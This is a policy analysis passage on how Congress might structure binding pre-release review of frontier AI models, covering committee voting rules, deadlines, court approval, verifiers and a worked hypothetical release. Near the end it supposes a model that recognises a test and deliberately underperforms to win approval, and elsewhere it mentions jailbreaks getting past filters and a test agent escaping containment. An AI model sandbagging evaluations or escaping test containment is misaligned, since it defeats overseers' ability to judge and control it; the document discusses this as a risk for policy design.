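Congress would also have to decide what happens to Commerce's present powers. Otherwise, a developer could pass the committee's review and still receive an is-informed letter soon afterward. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would make an emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce could still claim other grounds for a restriction, such as use by foreign military intelligence,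 which Lutnick cited in June. A safer arrangement would bar Commerce from restricting an entire model that the committee had cleared, while letting it block particular customers.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, describes arrangements that range from requiring one agency to consult another to requiring the other's consent before it acts. Freeman and Rossi argue that coordination can preserve the benefits of overlapping expertise, which merging the agencies might lose. Under the kill switch bill, Homeland Security would consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but could ignore them both. A committee vote would give the other agencies more power, provided that members see the evidence in time to form an opinion.

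Commerce could chair the AI committee because it has the testing centre and the licensing staff, but as chair of the export committees it has controlled access to files that other agencies needed. The NSA, another possible chair, has its own conflict of interest over software flaws. As in CFIUS, the chair could lead each case jointly with an agency that knows the subject. If Commerce were chair, the NSA could co-lead on cyberattacks, Energy on nuclear risks, and Health and Human Services on biological ones. All members should receive the whole file on the same day, so that no agency has to object just to see a report.

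### How many objections should stop a model?

The effect of a voting rule is easiest to see in a toy case with invented numbers. Suppose that five agencies review each model and that each objects with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. If approval has to be unanimous, the chance that a model gets through is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If a majority has to object, the chance that the committee blocks it is

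10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent. The same agencies with the same opinions would therefore stop 41 models in 100 under the first rule and fewer than one in 100 under the second.

In practice, the agencies' objections would not be independent. The agencies would read the same test results, so a model that completed a network attack would worry several of them at once. Members without their own hackers might follow the NSA. All the members also serve the same President, who could tell them how to vote.

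A second toy case allows for the shared evidence. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that each agency objects to a dangerous model with a probability of 0.55 and to an ordinary one with a probability of 0.05. The average is still 0.1, but the objections now tend to come together:

| Objections needed to block | Dangerous models blocked | Ordinary models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 23% |
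| Two | 87% | 2.3% |
| Three | 59% | 0.1% |

With these numbers, requiring two objections looks like a good compromise. It catches most of the dangerous models, delays few ordinary ones and prevents a single agency from holding up a release to win an unrelated argument. A different rule could be better if the numbers were different. A new committee could record its members' votes for a year before making them binding, then compare those votes with what the models did after release. No voting rule would help much if the White House told all five agencies how to vote.

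The committee would also need a rule for lifting restrictions. Removing a company from the Entity List takes a unanimous vote, which would be a bad model for AI because test results become outdated within months. Restrictions could expire unless the committee renewed them on new evidence. The FRONTIER Act does this for emergency orders, which last 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final.

### When the deadline passes

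The American AI Security Act lets a developer release its model if the government misses its deadline. Under the kill switch bill, a company's petition to Homeland Security to reconsider an order counts as denied if it goes unanswered for five days. Both defaults reward delay. A developer may answer questions slowly if it can release its model once the testers run out of time. Officials can block a model without giving a reason if unanswered requests count as refused, much as BIS left licence applications undecided in 2025.

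Pausing the review deadline while a developer answers questions would deal with slow answers, but officials could then ask questions just to delay a decision. The statute could allow only one such pause, of limited length. It could also make what happens after a missed deadline depend on how easily the developer could reverse the release. The developer might then be allowed to give access through its own servers to organisations whose identity it had checked, but not to publish the weights.

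The deadline must also be realistic. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, or roughly two a month. If models arrived at that rate and the committee took 60 days to review each one, it would have about four reviews running at any time. The committee would have more difficulty if five developers all finished a model in the same week, because the testers would need the same classified computers.

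### Criteria and the tests behind them

A committee could keep its test tasks classified but publish its procedure and a description of its threshold, for the reasons raised in the dispute over the August framework. It would also need to say how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and likelihood of both. This standard is sensible in theory, but officials would have to weigh the value of faster medical research against a small chance of a deadly attack, and neither figure is known with much confidence.

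The bill is also unclear about whether a danger counts if other models pose it too, which was the main disagreement over Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which might exclude help that eight other models already give. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. A committee should settle this in its rule in advance, preferably by judging a model on what it adds to the tools an attacker already has.

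The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in one blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is less of a problem for hacking than for a model's tendency to escape control, because testers can watch a model attack a practice network. The committee could make binding decisions only on cyber risks at first and treat its other findings as advice until the methods improve.

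The FRONTIER Act also relies on a computation threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Commerce could raise but not lower, even if better training methods made smaller models dangerous.

### Should a judge decide first?

The proposals offer developers different protection. Under the kill switch bill, a company has 48 hours to petition Homeland Security and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The petition does not suspend the order, and defying the order can cost $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and then access to the courts. A presumption in the government's favour is easier to defend under the kill switch bill, because it covers incidents that have already happened, than it would be for orders based on forecasts.

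Under a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, Commerce could suspend a model only with approval from the federal district court in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other agency could halt a model on its own authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft sensible but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to UA.News' *Anthropic circulates AI bill among US lawmakers*. Anthropic's experience in June gives it an obvious interest in slowing officials down, but it also shows why a court might be useful.

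The FRONTIER Act might not have changed much for Anthropic that month. The controls lasted 18 days, so they would have fit within one 45-day provisional order, which requires only a preliminary finding by the Secretary. But Commerce would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and to give the company a chance to fix the problem first unless the danger was too immediate to wait.

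The design could combine both approaches by letting the committee act alone for 14 days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. The judge could read classified evidence in private and check that the committee had followed its criteria, without repeating its technical work. An agency that lost a vote would need a separate way to appeal to the President. It should have only a few days to appeal, and its head should have to sign the appeal, as in export licensing.

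### Testers, favourites and allies

Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The NSA has both for cyber risks, but its staff have other work. A June amendment to H.R. 9363, from the House Science Committee (2026), would establish a testing centre, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, by statute, which could make it harder for an administration to close or neglect. Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938 would put an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without complying. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from a group concerned about human extinction, welcomes the bill because it would help the government better understand a fast-moving field. The committee could use experts from all these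 places if Congress paid for them and they received clearances before the first urgent case.

Private verifiers could add staff quickly, but under the FRONTIER Act each developer would choose its own verifier. The bill would make independence from the AI industry a condition of a verifier's licence. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent. Even so, a verifier with one large client would have a strong reason to keep that client happy. The committee could weaken that incentive by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a fee on all covered developers.

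Officials can also favour particular companies. Commerce may soon own shares in quantum companies whose exports it licenses, and a future administration could buy shares in an AI developer. Members whose departments have a financial interest in a developer or its close rivals should have to withdraw from the case. The committee could also run the same tests on comparable models and record every contact with the White House about a pending decision. After a delay, it could publish its reasons without the sensitive details. These measures would make it harder for a President to reward a friend quietly, but they would not prevent such favours.

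The June order badly affected allies, although nobody had accused them of anything. The committee could avoid repeating this by copying the IEC exception for quantum computers. Organisations in countries with equivalent security and testing rules would get access to a restricted model on the same day as vetted American organisations. Allied testers such as AISI could also share their results, so that developers would not have to repeat each test in every country. Warner told Reuters that British protocols could be a template for American ones, according to *'I'm not a doomer'* (2026). The State Department would be the natural adviser on which countries qualify.

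### A draft rule on the five duties

A rule could cover any model that had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, or that had completed a standard simulated network attack in at least 10 percent of attempts. The first test tells a developer early that it should prepare for a review, and the second catches a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. The figure of 10 percent is only an illustration. The developer would notify the committee 90 days before the planned release and then have these duties:

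| Duty | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Describe the worst plausible harms from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Say who could cause them, what the model adds to existing tools, and which test results would stop the release. |
| Red teaming | Give government testers 30 days with the finished model and with a version without filters. Agree the tools, budget and number of attempts in advance, and report every result. |
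| Safeguards | Measure how often attacks succeed and how often filters block legitimate work. Keep a tested way to slow, restrict or shut down the model. |
| Cybersecurity | Require two people to approve access to the weights, cap outgoing data, and report a theft within 24 hours. |
| Monitoring | Watch for repeated attacks, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and return for review before a substantial change. |

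Missing test results would count against the developer, as missing customer information does under the November rule on chips. If a small developer could not run a test itself, a government laboratory would have to run it on request.

Unlike the January 2025 rule, this one would also protect weights that stay in the United States. It would cover only the models above, so operators of small models would not have to build windowless server rooms.

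The red-teaming rule would also need the containment conditions that the British incident of July 2026 made necessary. If an agent still reached a real person or company, the developer would have to report it, even though it happened during a test. The kill switch bill would leave out these cases and give developers 15 days to report others, which is a long time when agents can spread through a network in hours.

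That bill does offer a useful list of responses short of a shutdown. Officials could have a developer slow the model down, disable one ability, suspend some users or return to an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act gives good examples of substantial changes to a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, adding a risky feature or releasing the weights.

### One model from notification to monitoring

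Suppose Calder, an invented Ohio company, wants to release a model called Heron on 1 June 2028. Calder has used 2 × 10²⁶ operations on the model, so it notifies the committee on 3 March. The committee's five voting members are Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Any two of them can restrict a model by objecting.

In its risk assessment, Calder names criminals attacking hospital networks as the main danger. It commits to delaying the general release if more than five attacks in 1,000 get past its filters. Government testers receive both versions of Heron on 1 April, which starts the 30-day clock. The version without filters completes a simulated network attack in 6 of 20 attempts. The Department of Energy finds no significant nuclear risk. The Department of Health and Human Services finds that people plan a dangerous biology experiment only slightly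 better with Heron than with a search engine.

The filters are the problem, because they let through 15 attacks in 1,000. At that rate, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If Calder closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 7 percent, but an attacker could still make 50 attempts by opening ten accounts.

Defense and Homeland Security object on 1 May. The committee allows Calder to offer Heron to 150 organisations whose identity it has checked, including a Canadian hospital group, while it improves the filters. The committee also gives Calder written reasons and uses its 30-day extension. Inspectors examining the weights find that one engineer acting alone can copy the files, so Calder changes its access system before the limited release begins.

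By 20 May Calder has a new filter and requires identity checks for security work. The testers repeat the 1,000 attacks, add some new ones and find that about 2 in 1,000 succeed, so an attacker who tries five times has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding. The filter also blocks 4 percent of legitimate programming requests, up from 3 percent, which the committee accepts. Homeland Security drops its objection. Only Defense still objects, and its Secretary decides not to appeal to the President. Heron goes on general release on 1 June.

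In August, Calder's staff notice forty accounts asking about the same model of hospital pump. They close the accounts, warn the manufacturer and report the incident the next day. The committee requires Calder to switch off one of Heron's tools until the manufacturer has repaired its software, but not to shut down all of Heron or identify every user's nationality.

A year later, Calder wants to publish Heron's weights, a change substantial enough that the committee reviews Heron again. Its decision depends on whether comparable weights are already available from a Chinese developer, which nobody could have judged reliably in 2028. If they are, a refusal would achieve little. Otherwise, the committee might delay publication to give software companies a few more months to repair the flaws that Heron can find.

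The example assumes that Calder reports honestly and that the tests work. If Heron had recognised the simulated network as a test and deliberately performed below its ability, it might have received general approval on 1 May. Monitoring would then be the first real chance to discover the mistake.

### Binding, voluntary or no review?

The strongest argument for binding review is that it could keep developers from skipping tests as they race to release models. A developer that expects a rival to release a model next week has a reason to skip a voluntary test, even if it would prefer everyone to test. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported slower development. A company that slows down alone loses customers, but a binding rule delays its American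 rivals as well. Gottheimer said that the June order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

The same argument doesn't work for Chinese laboratories, which could continue to publish their weights. This limits how long a delay is worthwhile. A 60-day review fits within the American lead of four to eight months, but several consecutive reviews might not. Large companies may also favour rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. A narrow rule with free government testing would reduce this problem.

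Supporters of voluntary testing worry that governments would misuse a veto. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) describes how China began by registering algorithms and reviewing their security, and later withheld approval until models conformed to official ideology. An American administration might first ask for protection against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with its policies. He prefers CAISI's existing tests because developers already take part and officials can't demand concessions in exchange for approval.

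This is a serious objection, and the safeguards against favouritism would only partly answer it. But in June 2026, a month after Loesel wrote, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models without any review law, so the government has the leverage he fears whether or not Congress creates a committee. A statute that listed the permitted grounds, excluded a model's political views and gave developers a prompt hearing could leave officials with less power over developers than they have now, though a vague statute would make matters worse.

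Others would skip prior review and deal with harm when it occurs. Representative Roger Williams, a Texas Republican, wanted to start by letting the private sector compete and grow. Without prior review, new models would reach hospitals and network defenders sooner, and tests that may turn out to be wrong would not delay them. Officials could still prosecute criminals, and courts could make careless developers pay for damage. If Congress also required a reliable way to shut models down, the government could respond to real incidents instead of predictions.

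Warner replies that "we can't wait to have an incident and then look back". Compensation is little use to the victims of a deadly attack, and the developer may be unable to pay it. Once a model's weights are published, no later order can substitute for advance review. Waiting is more reasonable for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can restrict it the same day. The case for reviewing such a model in advance depends on how much harm it could do before anyone noticed.
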